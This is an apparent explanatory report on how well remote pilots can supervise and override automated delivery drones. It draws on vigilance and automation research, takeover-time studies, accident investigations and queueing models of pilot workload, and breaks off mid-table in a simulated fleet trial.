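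One of the jobs left to people is to check that the automation is working. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's research to argue that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that an audible automatic alarm has to do it. Her conclusion is stronger than the clock test supports, since participants who detect fewer signals still detect some. But it is a reasonable rule for designers, who cannot rely on a pilot to be paying attention when a drone fails.

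The alarm has the same problem, because somebody has to notice when it stops working, and operators will not check it carefully if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Bainbridge also doubted the traditional solution of making operators keep a written log of the readings, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

Her second argument is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," even if the operator never loses concentration. A company automates a decision because a computer can make it faster, more precisely and with more information than a person can. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

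An Amazon pilot might face this problem when an MK30 suddenly turns to avoid something. The turn could be a correct response to a small plane or a mistaken response to a bird, and the two would look much the same on a map. The pilot would need to know what the drone had detected and what it should have done to decide whether to intervene. The manoeuvre would probably be over by the time the pilot worked this out.

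Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If one of a drone's motors slowly loses power, the autopilot makes the other motors work harder and the drone stays on course. The pilot sees a normal flight until the other motors reach their limit. Bainbridge recommended that automation should monitor for unusual changes like this and that automatic systems "should fail obviously."

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's experiments and on experience in industry, and did not test it herself. The argument is also stronger for some faults than for others. A pilot can see that a drone is heading for a new crane, or that the weather has turned bad over half the delivery area, without following the software's calculations. The pilot only has to judge whether the result is acceptable. The task becomes nearly impossible when the fault is quick or hidden, or when the right action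 depends on data that only the drone has.

She did not want to remove the human operator. She thought that the operator's contribution might become more important as a system became more advanced, and that the public would not accept high-risk systems without people in them. She complained that designers relied on the operator without asking whether anybody could do the job.

### Why most alarms may be false

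An alarm seems the obvious answer to wandering attention. But when real emergencies are very rare, even an accurate alarm will mostly be wrong.

Suppose a company makes 6,000 flights a day, close to Amazon's recent pace, and one flight in 10,000 has a real emergency. Suppose also that an alarm detects 95% of emergencies and goes off on 1% of the flights without one. The emergency and alarm rates are invented. In ten days, the company makes 60,000 flights and has about six emergencies. The alarm catches 5.7 of them on average and also goes off on about 600 other flights, so about 1 in 106 alarms is real.

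A better detector does almost nothing to improve this, as the table shows. What matters is how often normal flights set the alarm off.

| Emergencies detected | Normal flights that set off the alarm | Alarms in ten days | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 606 | 1 in 106 |
| 100% | 1% | 606 | 1 in 101 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 66 | 1 in 12 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 12 | 1 in 2 |

In the first case, pilots will see about 105 false alarms for every real one. They will learn, correctly, that any particular alarm is almost certainly false, and some will start to acknowledge alarms without investigating. This differs from complacency about a silent system, but either can leave a real emergency without a response.

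A company may therefore do better with a less sensitive alarm. Suppose pilots take only half of the alarms seriously when nearly all of them are false. With the 95% detector, they then act in about 48% of emergencies. Now suppose engineers raise the threshold, so the alarm detects only 80% of emergencies but goes off on just 0.1% of normal flights. If pilots take 90% of those alarms seriously, they act in 72% of emergencies. An engineer who tested the alarm without the pilots would have chosen the more sensitive one.

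Staged alerts, such as the yellow and red warnings in the UPS plan, can reduce this trade-off because an early caution can be given without requiring action, but they do not remove it. If nearly every yellow warning is followed by no problem, pilots will learn to wait for red and lose the extra time that yellow was supposed to give them.

### What happens as automation does more?

Engineers can respond to this by giving the drone more to do, so that it needs the pilot less often. But the pilot will then probably be less ready when the drone does need help. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for this pattern in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

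The researchers divided automated systems into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system had a higher degree of automation if it handled later stages or did more of the work within a stage. Because the original experiments used very different measures, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of +1 would mean that performance always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 that it always fell.

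More automation generally meant better performance while the automation was working, with an average score of +0.51 across 16 experiments, but worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over, with an average of −0.34 across nine experiments. People also tended to understand less of what was going on under higher degrees of automation, although only five of 11 experiments showed this loss, while four found no effect and two found the opposite.

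The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that choose an action. In these experiments, the score for normal operation rose to +0.68 and the score after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers' explanation was that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so they lose this awareness when the machine chooses for them.

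To avoid other aircraft, a UPS pilot chooses the manoeuvre, while Amazon's drone chooses its own. By this reasoning, the UPS pilot should be better prepared when the system fails. But UPS depends on its pilot in every conflict, so the pilot could still miss more conflicts in total.

The scores come from rankings, so −0.90 means that more automation nearly always went with worse performance after a breakdown, but it doesn't measure how much worse. It is also based on six experiments at most. After a breakdown, the participants had to do the whole task by hand, whereas a delivery pilot usually only has to choose Hold, Return or Land.

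Jamieson and Skraaning have a deeper objection to this kind of evidence. They doubt that experimental findings about levels of automation can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that nobody can work out from simpler ones. They would rather derive principles from observing complex work. A delivery control room, with its phone calls, shift changes, weather and software updates, is complex enough for their warning to apply.

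### How close do the experiments come to delivery work?

One of the closest comparisons is a four-hour experiment by Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. According to MIT News, participants supervised four simulated drones and created search tasks for them. Software scheduled the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly, and the system needed participants' input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

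The drone supervisors were distracted almost half of the time, and their ability to stay focused declined over the four hours. But some distracted supervisors still performed well. The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of it but scored only 1% lower, because he periodically turned his attention back to the drones and gave the automation just enough help when it needed it. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

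These results fit Moray and Inagaki's view better than the idea that a good supervisor never looks away. A delivery company that judged its pilots by how long they watched the screen might dismiss some of its best ones. But there were only five top performers, and their strategy may have worked because the system needed help often enough that a participant who checked every few minutes would usually soon find something to do. A delivery pilot who checked that often could go for weeks without finding anything, and might well begin to check less.

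Other differences between the laboratory and the control room would favour the delivery pilot, who has training, colleagues and a licence to lose, whereas a student loses nothing by missing a failure. But the evidence that these advantages prevent missed failures is weak. Three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts, and the researchers saw no sign that expertise changed the pattern, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in three experiments.

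Like remote pilots, drivers who use partial automation have to supervise a system that usually works. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, described the earlier research as mixed, with only some studies finding a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on. Drivers have an advantage over remote pilots because they can see the road and feel the car move even when they are not paying full attention.

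The largest difference is still how rarely anything goes wrong. In the Cummings experiment, the system needed the participant about eight to 24 times in a four-hour session. At a rate of one emergency per 10,000 flights, a delivery pilot supervising 200 flights per shift would face a real one about once every 50 shifts.

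## Is there time for a remote pilot to act?

A pilot who notices a problem still has to understand it, choose a command and get that command to the drone before the harm happens. A forecaster may give twenty minutes' warning of a squall, which is ample time for an attentive pilot, but a motor may fail with less than a second's warning, which is too little for the pilot to do anything. The value of override therefore depends heavily on which hazards the automation misses.

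### Eight seconds at 60 knots

The table breaks an intervention into six steps. The times are invented and somewhat optimistic, because they assume the pilot is looking at the right screen when the problem appears. The drone flies at 60 knots (about 31 metres a second), close to the cruising speed of Amazon's MK30.

| Step | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| The sign reaches the pilot's screen | 1 second | 31 m |
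| The pilot notices it | 2 seconds | 62 m |
| The pilot understands it | 2 seconds | 62 m |
| The pilot chooses and sends a command | 2 seconds | 62 m |
| The link delivers the command | 0.5 seconds | 15 m |
| The drone begins to respond | 0.5 seconds | 15 m |
| **Total** | **8 seconds** | **247 m** |

All six steps have to fit within the time budget, which runs from the first detectable sign of a hazard to the last moment at which a command can prevent harm. The budget ends some way before the collision, because a drone needs room to slow down. A drone flying at speed *v* and slowing at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. If the six steps take *t* seconds, the total distance is:

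**d = vt + v²/2a**

Suppose the drone slows by 3 metres per second every second. It then needs 159 metres to stop, on top of the 247 it has already flown, for a total of about 406 metres. If a crane becomes detectable 500 metres ahead, the time budget is 11 seconds and the pilot succeeds with three seconds to spare. At 400 metres, the budget is 7.8 seconds and the pilot is just too late. The drone would hit the crane at about 13 miles per hour instead of 69, so even a late command could reduce the damage, although the drone might still fall on somebody.

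At 30 knots the drone needs only 163 metres, well under half the distance it needs at 60 knots, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance by three quarters. A winged drone may need more room than the formula gives. The MK30, for example, has to change from winged to vertical flight before it can hover.

### What the command link adds

Delay on the command link counts twice, because the drone's status has to reach the pilot before a command can be sent back. Public figures for this delay are hard to find for delivery drones. If, for example, a drone reports its position once a second and each message takes 0.3 seconds, the position on the pilot's screen can be 1.3 seconds old. The command takes another 0.3 seconds to arrive, for a total delay of up to 1.6 seconds, in which a drone flying at 60 knots travels 49 metres.

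A delay like this matters more to a pilot who steers by hand than to one who picks Hold from a menu, because the pilot who is steering sees the result of every correction late and may overcorrect. Hold is a single command, so the delay affects it only once.

A lost link is worse, because the command never arrives. According to DroneDJ, a police drone searching above an Oxfordshire quarry at night lost its connection with the controller and was found the next day in a children's playground miles away. A drone may also fail to respond when the link is working. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, or AAIB (2022), described a DJI Matrice 300, a four-rotor drone popular with emergency services, that stopped responding as it came in to land in Gloucestershire and fell to the ground. The damage suggested, though not conclusively, that one of its folding arms had come unlocked. The thrust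 from the rotor on that arm could then have varied too much for the drone to follow commands.

### Why understanding takes time

In the example, the pilot spends two of the eight seconds understanding the problem, and this step may be the hardest to shorten. Loss of situation awareness and skill slows a person who must take over from automation, which researchers call the "out-of-the-loop problem". Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

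Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey, some with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. The system's role ranged from giving advice to making every decision itself. The researchers then made the system fail, so participants had to decide alone.

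In Endsley and Kiris's study, participants who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions after it failed than those who had worked manually throughout. They still knew the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant. People who had kept some control over the decisions lost less of this understanding. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

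A remote pilot could read a delivery drone's speed correctly without knowing whether a strong headwind or a failing motor has slowed it down. These problems call for different responses.

The experiment is better evidence that automation slows people down than of how many seconds it adds, because its participants were choosing routes and nobody was in danger. The other half of the out-of-the-loop problem, loss of skill, probably matters less for delivery pilots, since choosing Return from a menu takes little practice.

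A pilot can also act before fully understanding the problem. If a drone seems to be heading somewhere strange, Hold is a reasonable first command whether the cause is a bad address or a bad map. It uses some battery but gives the pilot time to find out which. Hold only works, however, when the delay doesn't make the danger worse. It does not help a drone that is losing a motor, and it could keep a drone in the path of a helicopter.

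### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers much more often in cars than in drone control rooms. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may read or watch a video until the car signals them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to resume control and how much time they need.

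One review defines takeover time as the interval between an automated car's request for the driver to take over and the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. It cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019), covering 520 takeover cases. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A drone at 60 knots would cover 84 metres in the average time and 611 metres in the longest.

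Drivers on real roads appear to be faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. They warn that simulators and real cars can give substantially different results. The manufacturers' drivers may also have been unusually ready, since anyone testing an automated car has good reason to expect trouble.

Average takeover times hide the slowest responses, which are the most likely to end in an accident. A few responses are usually much slower than the rest. Suppose a pilot responds in 5 seconds nine times and in 25 seconds the tenth time. The average is 7 seconds, so allowing 8 seconds looks sufficient, but the pilot would still respond too late one time in ten.

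A safe recovery also takes time after the first input. Researchers in the review recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from these budgets and found that drivers had an average of 6 seconds left to carry out the manoeuvre. They concluded that this buffer may need to be two or three times as long as the takeover itself.

That conclusion is plausible, but the 6 seconds partly reflect how researchers designed their experiments. In most of the studies the review lists, the recommended time budget was the longest one tested, or longer. Finding that drivers do better with 7 seconds than with 4 does not show that 7 seconds is enough.

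Zhang and colleagues also found that people take longer to respond when they have more time. In one experiment in the review, drivers took 2.07 seconds to respond when they had 3 seconds and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. A quick response may therefore be a hurried one, and people tend to drive worse after a takeover when they had little time to respond. So a delivery company should be careful about using its pilots' response times on ordinary days to predict how they would behave in an emergency, when they might respond faster but make worse decisions.

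Another experiment gives some support to the idea that understanding the situation is the slow part. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any level of traffic. Heavy traffic, which gave drivers more to make sense of, slowed them more than the call did, although differences between individual drivers were larger than either effect.

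### Why a pilot is not a driver

These figures probably understate how long a remote pilot would take to respond. In a takeover experiment, timing starts when the car issues a takeover request, so the automation has already detected the problem. Override is most valuable when the drone's automation has missed a problem, and in those cases the pilot may get no request at all. The time the pilot takes to notice the problem then adds to the takeover time.

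Drivers also have an advantage over remote pilots because they see the road directly rather than relying on a map, and their braking commands don't have to cross a radio link.

In other ways the pilot has the easier job. A driver has to steer and brake well for several seconds after taking over, whereas a pilot who selects Hold leaves the flying to the autopilot. The pilot therefore needs no direct equivalent of the buffer that drivers need for the manoeuvre, although the drone still needs time to carry out the command. Delivery pilots are also trained for the job and are not supposed to do unrelated things, such as watching films, while on duty.

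These differences have opposing effects, so a figure such as 2.72 seconds is best treated as a rough minimum for a pilot who has just received a clear alert, and is a poor estimate for one who has to discover the problem. Measurements of delivery pilots at work would be much more useful than any driving study, but public ones are hard to find.

### Hazards that leave seconds

The range of possible response times matters less once we sort hazards by how much warning they give, because many of the warning times fall well outside that range. The warning times in this table are rough judgements.

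| Hazard | Likely warning | What a remote pilot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Thin wire, sudden motor failure | None, or a few seconds | Almost nothing |
| Approaching helicopter | Tens of seconds | Order the drone out of the way, if the alert is prompt |
| Drone straying from its route | Seconds to minutes | Hold, recall or end the flight |
| Approaching storm | Minutes | Recall drones and stop launches |
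| New crane | Hours or days, if somebody reports it | Suspend the route |

A drone that first detects a wire 60 metres ahead at 60 knots will reach it in two seconds. It needs 159 metres to stop in the earlier example, so it would hit the wire even if the pilot ordered a stop at the moment of detection. The pilot could not react fast enough to make it climb or turn, and the drone itself might not either. Hazards near the ground can appear just as suddenly. UKNIP's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes Onto Driveway During Delivery in Darlington* reports Amazon's early assessment that an object sticking up above the roof of a moving vehicle had touched the drone during a delivery in the English town.

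A pilot may get little or no warning of a motor failure. A police drone in Norfolk gave its pilot "one second's warning" before it fell, according to Police Professional's *Crash warning issued over police drones*. In 2025 a Matrice 300 fell in County Durham without any warning, according to the AAIB. CHIRP's *Drone Feedback* (2022), a bulletin of confidential safety reports, describes a drone that was already falling at 22.3 metres a second when it produced warnings of a motor or propeller fault. The pilot found them in the flight log afterwards.

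When a motor failed on a DJI Matrice 210 in March 2019, the drone fell about 300 feet in an estimated five seconds, according to the AAIB (2020). The pilot shouted "look out, move" to the people below. This was probably the only useful thing left to do, and a pilot in a control room in another state could not have done it.

Some delivery drones should cope better than these did. The MK30 has six propellers, so losing one may be less serious than it is for a drone with four. The Matternet M2 has only four, but it deploys its parachute without waiting for the pilot, which is sensible given how little warning there can be.

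### Nine seconds over West Bridgford

At about 4:23 a.m. on 1 June 2026, a 7.2-kilogram Matrice 300 drone fell onto a residential street in West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire, while police were using it to search for suspects. It hit nobody, but the AAIB thought it would probably have killed anyone it struck. The British news site UKNIP described the investigators' findings, published on 12 November, in two articles.

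The drone had been flying for just over four minutes when the controller displayed an instruction to land and check the sleeves that lock the motor arms, according to UKNIP's *Police Drone Crash in West Bridgford Could Have Killed* (2026). It was about 380 feet up and 355 metres away, and the pilot began to bring it back. Nine seconds later, the controller displayed several more warnings, including a propulsion fault and an instruction to make a forced landing. The pilot looked up and saw the drone falling. At about 250 feet it was descending at 3,740 feet a minute, or 42 miles per hour.

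This pilot noticed the warning, understood that the drone had to land and acted within nine seconds, but it made no difference. The drone would have had to average 88 miles per hour to get back in that time. Landing immediately would not have worked either, because a descent from 380 feet at 5 metres a second takes 23 seconds. Even with an instant response, the drone would still have been about 70 metres up when the later warnings appeared.

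The first warning was also easy to misjudge. An instruction to land and check a part sounds like a maintenance problem, and a pilot whose drone is over houses at night has good reason to prefer the prepared landing site to the street below. The wording, as UKNIP reported it, did not indicate that the drone had seconds left.

The pilot had much more time to act before takeoff. The investigators found that the locking collar on the rear right arm was disengaged, and DJI, the manufacturer, concluded that the arm was not correctly installed. The pilot had put the arms in position at the start of the shift, but the police checklist did not require checking them again before each flight. The pilot had also not signed off the required checklists for either flight that morning. Someone who tugged on the arm before launch might well have found the fault and had plenty of time to fix it.

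The time a pilot has to act therefore depends on the kind of hazard and on when someone first looks for signs of it. The loose collar could have been detected before launch, when the pilot could simply have kept the drone on the ground. By the time the drone's own monitoring produced a warning, it was probably too late to act. Investigators had seen this fault before, when an arm folded on another Matrice 300 just after launch in Chester in 2021. The AAIB (2022) attributed that accident to an arm that did not appear to have been locked in place.

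### When a few more seconds matter

Some hazards develop more slowly than a sudden motor failure but faster than a storm, and for these the pilot's response time decides the outcome. The AAIB described a flight in which the operator of a Parrot drone saw vibrations in the camera picture about 45 seconds after takeoff. He turned the drone through a full circle to check that he still had control, and he did. Seconds later it stopped responding properly, then flipped over and fell into a small residential street. The flight lasted 81 seconds, so roughly 36 seconds passed between the first vibration and the crash.

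An immediate landing might have saved the drone, if there was clear space below. But the operator's check was a reasonable way to find out what was wrong, and a shaking picture does not always mean a crash is coming. The check used some of the time he had to act, and he did not know how much time that was.

An encounter with another aircraft also tends to leave the pilot tens of seconds. Suppose a helicopter at 120 knots and a drone at 60 knots are heading straight for each other, so they close at 180 knots. Under Europe's SORA risk assessment, operators may assume that an observer can spot aircraft up to two nautical miles away. At that distance, the two are 40 seconds from meeting. If the drone needs 15 seconds to get out of the way, the time budget is 25 seconds. If the observer's message takes 15 seconds to reach the pilot, the maximum SORA allows, 10 seconds remain for everything else.

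Ten seconds is enough for an alert pilot but may not be for a distracted one. Halving the drone's speed would delay the meeting by only 8 seconds, because the helicopter accounts for most of the closing speed. An earlier or faster alert would help more, and a drone that avoids the helicopter by itself could save most of the 25 seconds.

With somewhat more time, a person can consider things that a simple automatic response would not. On a test flight described in AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a drone with a faulty navigation module ignored its geofence, and its ground crew failed to regain accurate control. The operator confirmed that the drone was not over a populated area before ending the flight, which sent it straight down. Ending the flight immediately could have been much worse if there had been houses underneath.

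This is good evidence that override can work, though the conditions were favourable. The crew was testing the drone in an authorised area, so it had reason to watch for faults. Even so, the operator later changed the interface to give the pilot a clear alert when the position data look wrong, as AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N/A* (2026) notes.

Automatic termination is much faster than a remote pilot but may not account for what is below. In March 2025, one of 540 drones flying together in Durham climbed out of its geofence because of unreliable position data, and software automatically cut its motors. According to the AAIB, it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the edge of the area the organisers had kept clear. No supervisor could have watched 540 drones closely enough to do better, but the software could not control where the drone landed.

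### Hazards that leave minutes or hours

A pilot with twenty minutes' warning of a squall has a much easier task. Suppose an MK30 is at the edge of its 7.5-mile range when the warning arrives and has to fly home into a 20-knot headwind. Its ground speed falls from 58 knots to 38, so the return takes about 10 minutes instead of just under seven. The pilot therefore has nearly 10 minutes to order the return, and taking a full minute to respond uses only about a tenth of that time. In West Bridgford, the whole interval between warnings was less than 10 seconds. The pilot can also cancel all launches that have not yet happened with a single decision.

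When a new crane blocks a route, early notice from the builder could improve safety more than a pilot's quick reflexes. Builders may put up the crane the day before it blocks the route, so if someone tells the company, it has hours to suspend deliveries or plan another path. Otherwise, the company first learns of the crane when a drone's sensors detect it a few hundred metres ahead, which leaves several seconds to act.

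We can use this to calculate the pilot's rescue rate, *p*, from the earlier formula. Suppose half of the hazards that the automation misses leave only seconds to act, and the pilot rescues none of those flights. Another 40% leave minutes, and the pilot rescues 60% of them. The last 10% leave hours, and the pilot rescues 90%. The overall rate is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 33%.

Training the pilot to respond two seconds faster would barely change that figure, because few of these hazards leave the pilot short by two seconds or less. Earlier warning would help more. If better sensors or reporting gave the pilot minutes in a fifth of the cases that now leave only seconds, the rescue rate would rise to 39%. Both figures assume that the pilot is free to respond. A pilot who is busy with another drone could use up all the available time before looking at the one in trouble.

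## How many drones can one person supervise?

Delivery companies have a strong financial reason to give each pilot more drones. Suppose a company makes 6,000 deliveries a day, about as many as Amazon makes, and each flight lasts 12 minutes. Over a 12-hour day, it has 100 drones in the air on average. It needs 100 pilots on duty at a time if each supervises one drone, but only five if each supervises 20.

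The number of drones one person can supervise depends on how often the drones need help, how long each problem takes, and whether several drones need help at once. Research does not point to a single limit. Most researchers have concentrated on how often problems occur and how long they take, but simultaneous problems probably matter most for safety.

### Fan-out

Researchers use "fan-out" to mean the number of vehicles one person can supervise before performance falls below a set standard. The best-known way of calculating it comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*.

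They began with the observation that most robots become less effective the longer people ignore them. One of their examples is a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops. Its neglect time is how long it can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Its interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out is then:

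**fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time**

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention takes up a tenth of a person's time, so its fan-out is 10.

Olsen and Goodrich divided an interaction with a robot into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning that plan into a command. A menu with Hold and Return options mainly shortens the last step. Choosing and understanding take longer as the fleet grows, because the person has more robots to search through and more situations to remember. A company therefore can't assume that times measured with one drone per pilot will still apply when each pilot supervises 20.

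Software can select which robot a person should attend to next, but it may select badly. Olsen and Goodrich gave the example of software that ranks robots by lack of progress. A robot with a broken wheel would stay at the top of the list, even if the best decision was to abandon it. In a delivery control room, a drone that had already landed safely in a field could stay at the top of the list while another drifted off course.

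Fan-out was designed to show how many robots a person can keep productive. A robot that has stopped at a tree loses only time, but a delivery drone may crash while it waits for help. The formula gives absurd results for rare emergencies. If one 10-minute flight in 10,000 has an emergency, and each emergency takes five minutes to handle, the neglect time is 100,000 minutes and the fan-out is 20,001. Those emergencies would take up very little of the pilot's time on average, but fan-out doesn't measure whether the pilot could save any of the drones.

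### The time drones spend waiting

People solve complicated problems one at a time, so a second drone that needs help has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identified three kinds of waiting:

- A drone waits during an interaction, while the operator works out the problem and sends a command.
- It waits in a queue while the operator helps another drone.
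- It waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs help.

Cummings and Mitchell treated the first kind as part of interaction time and added the other two to the formula as waiting time:

**fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If no robot has to wait, this gives the same answer as the original formula. For the robot that works alone for nine minutes and needs one minute of attention, two minutes of waiting reduces the fan-out from 10 to 4.

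The researchers tested the idea with 12 people, nine of whom had piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated military drones on missions to attack targets. Delays caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interactions and 35 seconds for queues. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator was not busy with anything else.

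Once Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time, the number of drones one person could theoretically supervise fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how the computer helped. The drop was 36% with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The operator's role in that version is close to the on-the-loop role of a delivery pilot.

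Another version highlighted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The researchers concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, which made problems more frequent than they would be on a real mission. But the basic finding should still apply to delivery drones, because a pilot cannot start solving a problem before noticing it, however few other drones need help.

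### A queue of 20 drones

Even a pilot who notices everything can keep drones waiting. Suppose each drone needs one minute of attention every 30 minutes on average, perhaps because something is blocking the delivery point. Twenty drones then make 40 requests an hour, which keep the pilot busy two-thirds of the time.

A pilot who is free for 20 minutes in every hour might seem to have plenty of time. But requests come irregularly, and some take much longer than others, so a queue forms during busy periods. If *s* is the average length of an interaction and *b* is the share of time the pilot is busy, the average wait before the pilot starts on a request is:

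**wait = s × b / (1 − b)**

With 20 drones, this gives a wait of two minutes. With 40% more drones (28), the pilot is busy 93% of the time and the wait is seven times as long, at 14 minutes.

| Drones | Share of time the pilot is busy | Average wait | Requests still waiting after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 12 seconds | 15% |
| 10 | 33% | 30 seconds | 30% |
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes | 63% |
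| 24 | 80% | 4 minutes | 77% |
| 28 | 93% | 14 minutes | 92% |

The last column matters because some hazards leave only a few seconds to respond. In the earlier example of an approaching helicopter, the pilot had 10 seconds left after receiving the observer's message. A pilot with 20 drones who handled requests in the order they arrived would not have started on 63% of such messages within those 10 seconds. Handling urgent requests first would help a great deal, provided the software could identify them.

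These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random, and one drone's problem does not make another's more likely.
- The lengths of the interactions follow an exponential distribution, which means that most are short and a few are very long.
- The fleet is large enough that drones already waiting do not noticeably reduce the rate of new requests.

The third assumption makes a big difference when the pilot is nearly always busy. A drone that is already in the queue can't join it again, so a long queue leaves fewer drones to make new requests. If the fleet had only 28 drones and the company launched no replacements, the average wait would be about three minutes. The wait reaches 14 minutes if the company keeps launching drones on schedule while the delayed ones hold in the air. That is nearly as long as the MK30's longest round trip, so some of the delayed drones could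 run short of battery before the pilot got to them. A company can avoid most of the extra wait by pausing launches when the queue grows.

The formula also assumes that pilots work equally well however busy they are. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, the pilot reaches that point with 21 drones.

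We can also use the queue to compare the two versions of fan-out. The original formula gives 30 drones, but with that many the pilot would never be free and the queue would keep growing. With 15 drones, the average wait is one minute, and the revised formula gives 29/2 + 1, or 15.5. The revised formula therefore supports at most about 15 drones, half the original figure. This estimate still leaves out problems that the pilot fails to notice.

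### When every drone needs help at once

Problems on different drones often have a common cause, so they can't be assumed to be independent. A storm can endanger every drone in the area, interference with satellite navigation can affect all of them at once, and a faulty software update can put the same mistake in each one.

Suppose a squall will arrive in ten minutes and the pilot needs one minute to deal with each of 20 drones. The pilot can deal with only ten before the squall arrives, and the last drone has to wait 19 minutes. One such squall would barely change the pilot's average workload for the year, so a company that used that average to decide how many drones each pilot supervises might not see the problem.

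One bad day can also account for most of the endangered flights. If a pilot supervises 200 flights per shift and one flight in every 10,000 has an emergency, the pilot will face about ten separate emergencies in 500 shifts. A single storm that endangers 20 more drones during that time would bring the total to 30. If the pilot rescues six of the ten separate flights but only five of the 20 in the storm, the overall rescue rate is 37%, compared with 60% for the separate emergencies alone.

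A command that recalls the whole fleet would help with the squall, because the pilot could give one order instead of 20. But if the depot can receive only one drone a minute, the last of 20 will wait 19 minutes in the air.

Recall is much less useful when satellite navigation fails, because the drones may be unable to navigate home and their positions on the pilot's map may be wrong. The pilot might then have to handle each drone separately, using whatever other information it can provide.

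Identical drones can all have the same software fault. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, point to experience in the nuclear industry, where such shared faults are the main common-cause concern with digital controls. The usual defence is to use systems with different designs. A company that flies one drone model with one software version doesn't have that defence, but it can limit the damage by installing each update on a few drones first.

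ALPA, the pilots' union, wanted the chance of several Amazon drones needing help at once to be "extremely remote." In FAA guidance, that phrase describes a failure that nobody expects in the life of one airplane, but that may occur a few times over the lives of all airplanes of that type. Gusts and satellite interference are surely more common than that, so ALPA's standard would probably prevent one pilot from supervising 20 drones unless the drones could handle these events without the pilot's help.

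### Sharing drones between pilots

Companies could also let several pilots share a larger fleet. If two pilots share 40 drones, a request waits only when both are busy. Under the same assumptions as before, the average wait falls from two minutes to 48 seconds, although each pilot still handles the work from 20 drones on average. NASA calls such arrangements "m:N," meaning *m* pilots for *N* vehicles, and published plans for research on them in 2022.

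The benefit of sharing is easily lost, because the pilot who answers may know nothing about the drone. If getting to know the drone adds 15 seconds to each interaction, the average wait rises to about 2.8 minutes, which is longer than if each pilot had kept 20 drones. The wait grows this much because the extra seconds keep pilots busy 83% of the time instead of 67%. Trials with real crews would have to measure this handover time to show whether sharing is worthwhile.

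Sharing also does little when all 40 drones need help at the same time, since each pilot still has 20 to deal with. A reserve pilot who normally supervises no drones would be more useful in a storm, but that pilot's salary would offset some of the money the company saves by assigning many drones to each pilot.

### A trial with 5, 10 and 15 drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise simulated fleets inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed the drones moving around a three-dimensional model of the city. The drones flew themselves, but pilots could change their routes or fly one at a time by hand. Pilots had to help when a drone lost satellite navigation.

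Each pilot did three seven-minute sessions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions. The safety questions covered how many drones had stopped working automatically, why they had stopped, and how many more were likely to stop in the next minute. Pilots scored between 0 and 1, and lost marks for missing a problem or reporting one that did not exist.

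| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

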